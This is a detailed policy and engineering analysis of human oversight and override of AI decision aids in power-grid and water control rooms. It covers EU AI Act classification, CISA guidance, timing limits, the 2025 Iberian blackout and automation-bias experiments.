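The consultation ran until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a vendor's guide, reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The final version will have to take account of the new definition of a safety component, which became law two months after the draft came out.

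The draft requires an infrastructure tool to protect the *physical integrity* of the infrastructure directly. The Commission lists six functions that count:

- detecting dangerous situations
- detecting a need for maintenance or inspection
- preventing physical harm
- limiting physical harm
- mitigating its consequences
- supervising another system that performs a safety function

It excludes tools that are "merely supportive, informational, organisational or optimisation-oriented". Under it, providers should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. By contrast, CIP's 15-minute test does not take redundant equipment into account.

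The draft's focus on physical integrity is narrower than the Act. Recital 55 also mentions systems that directly protect people's health and safety, and the Act's definition does not mention physical integrity. The water company's chlorine tool easily fits that definition because its purpose is to keep bacteria out of drinking water. But a strict reading of the draft would exclude the tool, since too little chlorine does not damage pipes or pumps. The Commission's own examples suggest a broader reading, because they include a tool that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water.

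The draft also requires the company using the tool to be a "critical entity", designated by a government under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, notes that the same AI system is therefore out of scope when a company without that status uses it. National grid companies will usually be critical entities. For a regional water company, the duty could depend on how its government applied the directive.

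This condition has a weak legal basis, and a court could well reject it. The Act uses the directive's definition of critical *infrastructure*, which covers any asset, network or system necessary for an essential service. Governments look for such infrastructure when they decide which companies to designate, so it can be critical before its owner is designated. Also, the word "critical" in Annex III comes before "digital infrastructure" and arguably doesn't apply to water or electricity.

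The Commission argues that a short list of high-risk uses keeps the rules targeted and proportionate, and spares most AI systems an unnecessary burden. Parliament and the Council gave a similar reason for revising the definition. They feared that the old one would cover systems that did not pose enough risk to be included. The argument has some force, because many forecasting tools make the grid cheaper and slightly safer to run, and protective relays still work if one fails. Expensive compliance could leave operators with older and worse forecasts.

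### How would four common tools fare?

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a web page that accompanies the draft, gives examples for each sector. The examples make it fairly clear whether the human oversight requirement applies to two of the four tools below.

| Tool | High-risk under the draft? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-anomaly detection | Yes, if it supports decisions on critical functions | It helps protect grid stability, load distribution or shutdown |
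| Demand forecasting | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Cybersecurity monitoring | No | Its only purpose is cybersecurity |
| Switching recommender | Unclear | The draft has no matching example |

The classification of grid-anomaly detection is less clear than it appears in the table. The high-risk example is a tool that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions. Another example, which is not high-risk, finds anomalies in grid data so that a "human operator" can check them. The Commission says this second tool merely enriches the decision-making process, but the first also supports people's decisions. The difference may be that the second tool's output is used for future improvements, though the Commission gives this only as an example of its use.

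A third tool predicts outages and warns the control room, whose operators can then switch loads to prevent them. The Commission classifies it as not high-risk because it is one precaution among several and cannot cause an outage by giving a false warning. That reasoning does not account for omission errors. If the tool fails to give a warning, operators could be unaware of a problem until a line has tripped.

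The Commission excludes demand forecasting tools from the high-risk class even when their errors matter. One of its examples is a tool that forecasts grid imbalances in 15-minute steps. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead companies, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but finds no direct link between the tool and the harm.

Cybersecurity tools are the easiest case because Recital 55 excludes them. The exclusion would probably cover even software that could disconnect an energy management system by mistake, so only NIS2's general security duty would apply.

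### Is a switching recommender a safety component?

Suppose a vendor sells a European grid company a co-pilot that proposes opening busbar couplers to prevent overloads. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it can be damaged or start a fire if it touches a tree. Preventing overloads therefore protects the grid's physical integrity and the people who live near the line. Like the anomaly detection in the high-risk example, the co-pilot supports decisions on load distribution and grid stability. Bad advice could also cause an overload, so the company's regulator could argue that a malfunction would endanger health and safety.

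The vendor has good arguments that the co-pilot is not high-risk. Protective relays disconnect a dangerously overloaded line whatever the co-pilot recommends, and under the draft, providers are to take such backups into account. Operators managed the grid without the tool before the company bought it. Its main commercial benefit is often that the company avoids paying power plants to change their output, which makes it look like an optimiser. The outage-warning tool in the Commission's examples is not high-risk, even though it also helps operators decide how to switch.

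The regulator could reply that a tool does not have to be indispensable to count as a safety component. Recital 55 describes safety components as systems that the infrastructure can function without, and the Commission uses the same reasoning to include a tool that detects heavy objects on weak bridges. But the Commission is inconsistent, because it excludes a traffic-analysis tool partly on the grounds that "traffic systems can function without it".

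The Commission also applies the failure part of the definition more broadly to products than to infrastructure. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the draft covers an AI system that improves the efficiency of a household gas appliance, even though the provider sells it as an energy saver, because its failure could cause a fire or carbon monoxide poisoning. If the Commission treated the switching co-pilot the same way, whether it counted as high-risk would depend on how much physical danger a bad proposal creates after the relays have operated.

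Under the current draft, a tool like GridOptions, which plans switching the evening before, is probably not high-risk. (The amended Act's list of AI technologies includes systems based on search and optimisation, so even the tool's first version might count as AI.) The answer is less clear for a live co-pilot, which would be more likely to qualify as high-risk if the vendor advertised it as protection against overloads. A system that opened couplers by itself would be the most likely to qualify, since the Commission includes AI that adjusts traffic lights but excludes AI that only analyses traffic.

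Splitting the product wouldn't help the vendor, because the Commission would assess a forecaster, an optimiser and a language model as a single system if they work together to produce one switching proposal.

The European Commission would also treat a general-purpose assistant as high-risk if the vendor's materials present it as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the sales brochure shows the assistant diagnosing a failing grid.

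### Tools that only advise

The draft therefore tends to exclude tools that inform or optimise, although people can over-trust both. This is hard to reconcile with Article 14, whose provision on automation bias particularly concerns systems that provide "information or recommendations". The provision will apply to many systems used in credit or recruitment, but it would rarely apply in control rooms, even though much of the AI used there provides information or recommendations.

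The draft is also inconsistent about how much influence advice has. It exempts some high-risk systems that only do preparatory work for a decision, such as sorting documents. A system that makes a specific recommendation cannot use that exemption, because the Commission considers that it "plays a decisive role" in the decision. The electricity examples, however, treat advice to the control room as only adding to the operators' options. For a tool that operators consult under pressure, it is safer to assume that the advice is decisive, at least until someone has measured how often they reject it.

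For AI outside the high-risk class, the Act's only duty specifically about staff's understanding of AI is in Article 4, on AI literacy. From February 2025, it required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, companies have only had to take measures to support the development of staff's AI literacy, and the amended text explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. A short course on how AI forecasts go wrong would probably be enough to comply, even if some control-room operators learned little from it.

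A provider that uses the exemption for preparatory tasks must document its reasoning and register the system. Neither duty applies if the provider decides that its tool was never a safety component, because the tool then falls outside Annex III, so outsiders may not learn of that decision. The Commission notes that infrastructure companies may require vendors to meet the high-risk rules when buying a system, whether or not the rules apply. A grid company could therefore use its contract to obtain all the human oversight measures in Article 14 for a demand forecasting tool.

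### Can a vendor make operators aware of their own bias?

Lawyers disagree about what the Act's provision on automation bias can achieve, even for tools that are clearly high-risk. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of over-reliance itself instead of only requiring awareness of it.

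Context is a serious problem in a control room because the vendor has little influence over it. The vendor designs the screen and writes the manual, but the infrastructure company decides how many alarms each operator handles, how long the night shift lasts and whether managers criticise people who reject the tool's advice. The Act partly addresses context, since Article 26 makes the company responsible for training and support.

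It is also unclear what a vendor must do to meet the duty. A warning about automation bias in the manual alone seems too little, because Article 14 requires that operators can *remain* aware of the bias and that their oversight is effective. A vendor would have a much better case if it had tested the interface with experienced operators and recorded whether they noticed deliberately introduced errors. But the Act does not expressly require such tests, and operators who know about the bias may still follow bad advice.

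An authority would struggle to prove a breach from a company's logs. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, 95 of them right, and the operators accept 97. They may have accepted all 95 good ones and rejected three of the five bad ones, or they may have rejected three good ones and accepted every bad one. The acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so the authority would first have to establish which recommendations were wrong. It would then have to show that the operators' mistakes came from over-reliance, and that the vendor's design contributed to that over-reliance.

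Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that harmonised standards should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. A good standard on oversight could set out what to test and how, so providers wouldn't have to guess what "aware" means.

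No standard for human oversight under the Act is ready. In 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management, and describes the rest as under development. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26. Until a standard or the guidelines appear, vendors have little official detail on how to design for oversight.

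### When do the duties start, and which tools escape them?

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council amended the Act to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses in Annex III, partly because the standards were delayed. Until then, Articles 14 and 26 don't bind vendors or infrastructure companies.

Many tools will remain exempt after that date, because the high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market or in service before then only if its design later changes significantly. According to the amending regulation, once one unit of a model meets that deadline, the whole model counts as having met it. If a vendor sells one copy of an anomaly detector in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 14, and the companies that buy it need not follow Article 26. This gives vendors a reason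 to launch early and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

It is unclear whether retraining would end the exemption. The amendment refers to changes in a system's "design", and whether new weights count is much the same question as under CIP-010. The Act treats a significant change much like a "substantial modification", which generally means one that the provider did not plan for when it first assessed the system's compliance. But a tool from before December 2027 may never have had such an assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the change with. A vendor that retrains an anomaly detector every month could argue that it is still the system it sold in 2027.

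High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they haven't been changed. A town department that runs its own waterworks would probably count as a public authority, but it is less clear whether a state-owned company such as TenneT would. If it doesn't, a national grid's control room could keep an unchanged older tool outside the Act indefinitely, while a town waterworks that is a critical entity would have to make its older tool comply.

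## What must an override include, and is there time to use it?

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) contains some of the most detailed official advice on overriding AI in infrastructure, but following it is voluntary. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies. A company that followed it could give control-room operators a workable override for problems that develop over minutes, such as most overloads. When voltage or frequency collapses within seconds, only automatic equipment can act in time, so people have to exercise oversight before and after the event.

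### What the agencies advise

The guidance covers *operational technology*, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its central advice is to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. If an AI tool only makes recommendations, the company can review them under its existing procedure for approving changes. An AI proposal to open a busbar coupler would then get the same scrutiny as an engineer's.

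The agencies are more cautious about AI that influences equipment directly, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. They suggest using safety thresholds, readings from a different sensor or changes in the system's state to determine when a person must step in. For example, a water company could let an AI tool adjust the chlorine dose by up to 5% but require approval for a larger change or whenever two sensors gave conflicting readings.

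Companies should also decide in advance when to go back to a system without AI. For example, a grid company might return to its older forecasting model if the AI's demand forecast was off by more than 4% for three hours in a row. The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

Vendors increasingly build AI into ordinary equipment, so the agencies advise customers to specify when they can disable it, "with control given to the operator". In this guidance "operator" usually means the company, so it is unclear whether the person on shift may switch the feature off. The company would have to settle that in its own procedures.

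CIP-007 mainly requires records of logins and malware. CISA and its partners go well beyond this, recommending that companies log an AI tool's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. An investigator could then tell whether the AI or a control-room operator opened a breaker. But if the operator opened it on the AI's advice, the log would attribute the command to the operator, so the company should also record which recommendation the operator accepted.

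The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and may miss a danger because the AI did not flag it. They recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or what they can see and hear. They strongly advise against letting language models make safety decisions, because the models can produce plausible but false answers. That advice is a year old and concerned weaker models than today's.

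A company could make much of this voluntary advice binding on a vendor by writing it into the contract.

### The parts of a working override

The combined advice implies that a control-room operator needs six things: a signal that something is wrong, independent information, authority, a working control, a safe state to return to, and practice. Suppose again that at one o'clock a co-pilot proposes opening a busbar coupler, based on a solar forecast that went wrong an hour earlier.

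Without a signal, the operator has no reason to doubt the proposal. The screen could show the forecast's age, or warn that actual solar output has drifted away from it. But a warning that is usually false soon loses its value, and the agencies advise companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose the co-pilot makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are dangerous, and a warning system flags 9 of those 10 and 5% of the sound ones. Only 9 of its roughly 59 warnings, or 15%, would be right. If it flagged 1% of the sound proposals, almost half of its warnings would be right, and operators would have a much better reason to take each one seriously.

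The operator then needs *independent information* to check whether the warning is right. The EMS can provide this if it receives current readings from the solar parks. If both systems use the same frozen meter, they will agree and both be wrong, so the company has to trace where each figure comes from.

An operator who finds an error in an AI recommendation still needs the authority to act on it. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), a technical note on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, reports that, across recent major events, operators did not feel empowered to depart from the market's generation schedule. Operators could feel similarly unable to reject AI recommendations if managers treat every rejection as lost money.

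The override control can also fail. A "reject" button might close the window while a switching sequence continues in the background. A "stop" command that runs through the AI's server will not work if that server has frozen. The company needs an independent way to stop the tool, and should test it while a sequence is under way.

Stopping helps only if it leaves the grid in a safe state. TenneT's default plan, which leaves all couplers closed, is an obvious state to return to, but it may also be the layout that causes the overload. An operator who rejects the co-pilot's proposal still has to remove the overload another way, such as by paying a power plant to change its output.

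Practice determines how quickly the operator can do all this. Someone who last planned switching by hand two years ago may still be able to do it, but not in time.

An override needs all six parts to work, so it can be unreliable even if each part is quite good. If each part worked 95% of the time and failed independently, all six would work only 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of the time. Failures in a real control room are unlikely to be independent. A storm can produce false warnings, stale data and a tired shift at once, and the AI is also most likely to be wrong in these conditions.

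### How much time do the standards allow?

NERC's standards give companies minutes to correct the problems that operators handle. A company has at most 30 minutes to correct a breach of a limit that protects against cascading outages. BAL-002, the standard on reserves, gives a company 15 minutes to restore the balance between generation and demand after the sudden loss of a large power plant. The company then has up to 90 more minutes to rebuild the reserves it used. The EU's system operation guideline also sets 15 minutes for restoring frequency in continental Europe.

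These deadlines are for finishing the job, so the operator has to decide earlier. The time people need to check an AI tool's advice and carry it out therefore matters more than the tool's speed.

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI assistant that needs little of that time, even with a model that is now three years old. The assistant monitored a simulated grid of 118 substations. When a line was about to overload, it searched for remedies and gave the operator a ranked list in under three seconds. The operator could test each remedy in a simulator before confirming one. The researchers reported no timings for the human steps, so all the figures below except the first are assumptions about a fairly calm shift.

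| Step | Time needed | Time since alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant ranks possible remedies | 3 seconds | 0:03 |
| The operator notices the alarm and reads the list | 1 minute | 1:03 |
| The operator compares the assistant's data with the EMS | 1½ minutes | 2:33 |
| The operator tests the best remedy in a simulator, including equipment failures | 2½ minutes | 5:03 |
| The operator consults the shift supervisor and decides | 1 minute | 6:03 |
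| The operator telephones the substation, whose staff repeat the instruction | 1 minute | 7:03 |
| Substation staff open the coupler | ½ minute | 7:33 |
| The operator confirms that the overload has gone | 1 minute | 8:33 |

Reading, checking and deciding take six of the eight and a half minutes, or about 70%. The AI takes three seconds, less than 1%, so a faster model would save almost no time, whereas halving the time for the data comparison and the simulation would save two minutes. Vendors who want to help operators who are short of time should therefore make advice quicker to check. One way is to attach the simulation results to each proposal, as this assistant did, but then the operator relies on the same tool for both the advice and the evidence for it.

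With a 30-minute limit, there is time for this check and a second attempt, but the operator must also leave time for a last resort. If disconnecting customers takes five minutes from decision to effect, the operator has to order it by minute 25, whatever the AI recommends. With a 15-minute limit, the operator has to order it by minute 10, so one who rejected the AI's first remedy at 6:03 would have about four minutes to find another.

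An operator runs out of time much faster when several problems occur at once. If three lines overload together and one person spends six minutes on each proposal, the third decision comes after 18 minutes. A second operator would help, and so would a plan that staff had already tested for that combination of overloads.

Checking the grid after switching can also be slow. EPRI notes that contingency analysis typically reruns every 5, 10 or 15 minutes. If operators switch several pieces of equipment between runs, the grid may be in a dangerous state that no screen shows yet. They can often start a run by hand, but they have to pause switching long enough to read the result.

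Fuxjäger and colleagues tested their AI's switching plans when the wind forecast was wrong, for instance by 10% across the grid. More than 75% of the switching actions still reduced overloads, but a small share left the grid much worse off than doing nothing would have, with potentially disastrous overloads. The rare bad proposal is hard to catch because an operator who accepted everything would usually do well. Today's tools probably make fewer such errors, but operators still need time for the six-minute check to find the ones that remain.

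The researchers estimate that operators have between a few minutes and several hours to apply a remedy, with the least time after an equipment failure or an unexpected swing. An operator with three minutes cannot complete the full check in the table, and can realistically only accept the advice largely unchecked or follow a plan prepared in advance.

### The Iberian blackout left no time for a decision

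On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within about 90 seconds, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, set up an investigation by 49 experts from grid companies, regional centres and regulators. Its summary, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, mostly in voltage control. AI is not among them, but the case is relevant to override because one of the available remedies required a person to act.

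Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. Lightly loaded lines produce it and push voltage up. Generators and large coils called *shunt reactors* can absorb it and pull voltage down. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, so when their output fell, they absorbed less and voltage rose. The high voltage made other plants disconnect to protect their equipment, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher.

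The times below come from ENTSO-E's briefing slides, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's account of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points on the Spanish grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 megawatts of generation |
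| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–18 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but Spanish operators connected them manually. At 12:32 about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators could not connect the rest in time, according to ENTSO-E. They had disconnected some of the unused reactors shortly before because voltage had dropped during two episodes of *oscillation*, in which power swings back and forth across the grid.

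A faster adviser would not have made this arrangement work. If an AI assistant had detected the rise at 12:32:00 and three seconds later recommended connecting reactors, the operator would have had 54 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected. At the pace in the worked timeline, the operator would still have been comparing data when the last link to France failed. An operator who accepted the advice at once might have connected a few reactors, but without checking the advice first.

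Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents ranks the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal as a major incident, but the high voltage that led to it was too brief to count as a separate violation. According to the part of the final report that the blog gruizlegal (2026) reposted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)*, voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, while the scale counts high voltage only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

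Automatic action was necessary, but Spain and Portugal had the wrong kind. Both countries' schemes for disconnecting customers at low frequency worked as designed but did not stop the collapse. Their designers had mainly prepared for a shortage of generation, but this collapse began with high voltage. EPRI points out that disconnecting customers can make high voltage worse. The expert panel recommended generators that respond directly to voltage, automatic control of shunt reactors, and defence plans that cover fast voltage changes.

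### Could people have prevented it earlier in the day?

Operators had much more time before 12:32. EPRI counts more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, including six on one reactor in three hours. In one ten-minute period, operators disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the settings of direct-current links. EPRI argues that operators switching at this rate can act faster than their tools can show the effects. Large swings around 10:30 had already made some customers' equipment disconnect, and EPRI asks why operators did not then start hydroelectric plants, which could have steadied the voltage.

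Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid company, disagreed, arguing that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for power plants that failed to control voltage as the rules required. Both accounts need some caution, because Red Eléctrica was defending its own operation of the grid, and two large electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's note and supplied much of its data. EPRI also worked from the panel's factual report of October 2025, not the final one.

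The panel's findings support part of each account. Some conventional plants provided less voltage control than they should have, and manual switching of reactors was too slow. Operators' measures against the oscillations worked but also raised the voltage. According to pv magazine, the panel also found that operators had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. This matters for override because operators had the authority to act and hours to do it, but lacked independent information about how small their margin had become.

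An AI tool could have helped that morning, for example by warning operators at 11:00 that the margin was shrinking. They would have had time to question the warning, check the generators' output and start another plant. By 12:32, it could have helped only if someone had already allowed it, or a simpler device, to act automatically.

### Data centres that disappear in seconds

North America has a related problem with data centres, whose consumption can drop suddenly or swing up and down. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) reports that NERC has analysed numerous disconnections since 2022 in Texas and the eastern grid that planning studies had not predicted. If a large data centre switches to its own backup power after a brief fault, the grid suddenly has too much generation, and frequency and voltage can rise.

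In May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest. According to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), drops and swings in large loads happen in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". A control-room operator may learn of a drop only after automatic controls have responded to it.

NERC's alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), lists seven "Essential Actions", nearly all of which take place before or after an event. Planners should model how each data centre reacts to a disturbance and study what happens if several drop out together. Companies should test new sites before normal operation begins, if possible with voltage 10% above and below normal. They should repeat their studies when a site's use changes, for example from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, and install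 recorders that capture what happens during a fault.

Only the seventh action mainly concerns people on shift. It calls for direct communication between control rooms and data centres so that operators can give instructions in time to prevent an emergency. That could help when a heatwave is coming or a site plans to increase its consumption, but not with a drop that is over before anyone can make a call.

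The alert states that companies are not obliged to take these actions and face no penalty for failing to. However, Utility Dive quotes NERC as saying that companies "must implement" them, and ReliabilityFirst used the same words in a letter to companies. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress by 3 August. NERC is also working on a binding standard for these loads.

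### Oversight when nobody can intervene

In these cases people oversee the automation by approving its settings beforehand and reviewing its performance afterwards. NERC's rules on remedial action schemes already work this way.

A shunt reactor might lower the local voltage by 8 kilovolts when it connects. Engineers might set its automatic controller to connect it at 418 kilovolts and disconnect it at 408. When the voltage reaches 418, the reactor brings it down to 410 and stays connected. If they had chosen 412 as the lower setting, the reactor would disconnect immediately, the voltage would return to 418, and the cycle would start again. The gap between the two settings therefore has to be larger than the reactor's effect on the voltage. The engineers must also choose a delay long enough that harmless spikes don't trigger the reactor, but short enough for it to stop a real rise.

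A reviewer has to compare these settings with those of other equipment. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age, which left a margin of 5 kilovolts or none. The panel also found generators that disconnected below the required voltage, some without any delay. Nobody could have corrected these settings during the collapse, but people had months or years to find them beforehand, so this was a failure of oversight.

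After an event, engineers should compare recordings with what the equipment was supposed to do. The expert panel wants grid companies to check every unexpected generator disconnection in normal operation, including those that cause no outage. A check can reveal a bad setting before it causes another disconnection, which may come when the grid has less margin. The control-room operator can still make some decisions in real time, such as starting another power plant or turning off an automatic scheme that is behaving oddly, but has to make them before the emergency.

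An AI controller is harder to approve in this way because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers rather than two voltages and a delay. Following the agencies' advice to set safe operating bounds, engineers could let the AI choose which reactors to use in ordinary conditions and have a simple relay connect them at a fixed voltage whatever the AI had decided. They would approve the relay's settings in the usual way and test the AI on recorded and simulated disturbances. They would have to repeat those tests after retraining the AI.

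EPRI's SAFERai.power project, which began in 2026, could help companies decide how much to leave to such a controller, but EPRI appears to have published only a plan for the project's framework so far. The framework would be most useful if it tied each level of autonomy to the time an operator has to respond, so that a company could not count an operator's approval as a safeguard when the operator has 54 seconds to give it.

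## Do people over-trust automated advice in controlled experiments?

Controlled experiments show that many people follow wrong automated advice even when they have the information to tell it is wrong. In the main laboratory studies, between about a fifth and three-quarters of participants followed an aid's first wrong diagnosis. The same aids usually made people faster and more accurate overall. There is much less evidence on licensed professionals in realistic control rooms, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

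### What happens when a flight aid fails?

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, gives detailed counts for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map. Half had the computer to help them.

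Across the eight trials, the aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong instruction on the other six. The researchers told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so any student who noticed a conflict knew to trust the gauges and the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Both groups faced the same events, so general inattention can't explain the gap. These misses were omission errors. Commission errors were more common. Students followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the aid's six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

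The students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they underrated it. On average, they thought it announced only 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

Students with the aid scored 89 over all 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. The unaided students did better only on the 12 events where the aid failed. On the other 88, students with the aid gave about 83 correct responses and those without it gave 72. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the results as a warning about cockpit design.

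The experiment is good evidence that an aid can stop people from looking at their instruments, but weaker evidence about control rooms, because the students had two five-minute practice trials and the joystick needed constant attention. The gauges also returned to normal after ten seconds, whereas a control-room operator with an overloaded line usually has minutes.

### Does expertise protect people?

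Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a similar test with professional pilots in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots, who were used to "glass cockpits", in which screens and computers replace most of the dials, flew simulated flights that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some of them formally accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

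That second result came from a post hoc analysis, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable makes pilots careful. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An investigator who asks an operator what the screen showed before a bad decision should therefore compare the answer with the recorded data.

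A better test of expertise compares the decisions professionals make when they receive good advice, bad advice and no advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes one such experiment, by Sarter and Schroeder, on pilots dealing with ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings requires a different response from ice on the tail. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do.

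Both aids greatly increased the number of correct decisions when they were right. When they were wrong, the pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the aircraft's movement contradicted it. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended an action. This experiment is stronger evidence here than the one with students using joysticks, because the pilots were professionals doing their own job.

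In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong recommendations from a decision-support system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the least experienced were more likely to follow them. Expertise therefore seems to reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

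### Fault diagnosis in a simulated control room

The closest laboratory match to a control room is AutoCAMS, a simulation of the life-support system in a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then lights up, and the operator must find the cause and order the right repair. The repair takes a minute, during which the operator controls the affected part by hand. The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a signal that appears at random.

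In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues trained 56 engineering students in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all of them passed a test on the faults. The researchers then divided the students into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three each had a different aid. The aids gave the same diagnoses but differed in what happened after a diagnosis.

The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly over about two hours and then got the 19th wrong. The researchers had told the students that the aids were not perfect and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

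| What the aid did | Closest control-room equivalent | Wrong diagnosis of the 19th fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no aid) | Working from the EMS alone | 1 of 14 people |
| Named the fault | A tool that diagnoses alarms | 6 of 14 |
| Named the fault and listed the actions to take | A switching recommender | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault and carried out the repair once approved | Active control with a human in the loop | 5 of 14 |

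Across the three aids, 18 of 42 people (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people with the same training but no aid did so. The differences between the three aids mean little, because one person more or less changes a group's rate by seven percentage points.

The share of participants who follow a wrong automated diagnosis varies a good deal between experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that it was 21% in an earlier AutoCAMS study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008). It was 75% in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a study by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey with only 24 participants. The experiments establish that the problem recurs among trained people who have time to check, but their figures are not a reliable guide to the error rate in a real control room.

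### How did the researchers measure checking?

Acceptance rates alone can't reveal over-trust, so Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared the checks people made with the checks they needed to make. AutoCAMS hides each reading until someone clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. The computer therefore records everything a person looked at before ordering a repair.

For each fault, the researchers worked out in advance which checks would confirm the diagnosis beyond doubt. The score is then:

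checking score = necessary checks made ÷ necessary checks

The simplest faults needed two readings, and others needed three or four. The hardest needed two readings and two small interventions in the system to tell similar faults apart. Someone who opened both readings but skipped the interventions would score 2/4, or 50%. Opening irrelevant readings would not raise the score.

On this measure, the people in the 2012 experiment were quite careful while the aid was working properly. They scored 93.5% on average, from about 98% on the simplest faults to 91% on the hardest. On the hardest faults, the group whose aid carried out the repairs skipped significantly more checks than the others, mostly by leaving out the interventions. People seem to cut back first on the checks that take the most effort, which in a control room would include a full simulation of a switching proposal.

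The measure depends on knowing which checks are sufficient for each fault, as is the case for every fault in AutoCAMS. This limits its use for grid companies. An engineer could list the checks for a stale solar forecast, but it is much harder to list everything an operator should examine before accepting an unusual change to the layout of the grid.

### Why did people who checked everything still follow wrong advice?

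People can make commission errors even after checking the automated advice. In the 2012 experiment, 18 people accepted the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed, even though those readings plainly contradicted the aid. The other seven had skipped a necessary check. The 2008 studies mostly supported the more obvious explanation, that people make these errors because they don't check.

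People who caught the error looked at each reading for much longer than they had on earlier faults, presumably because they had noticed that something didn't fit. People who missed it spent the same time as usual on each reading, and Manzey and colleagues suspected that they had gone through the checks without taking in what they saw.

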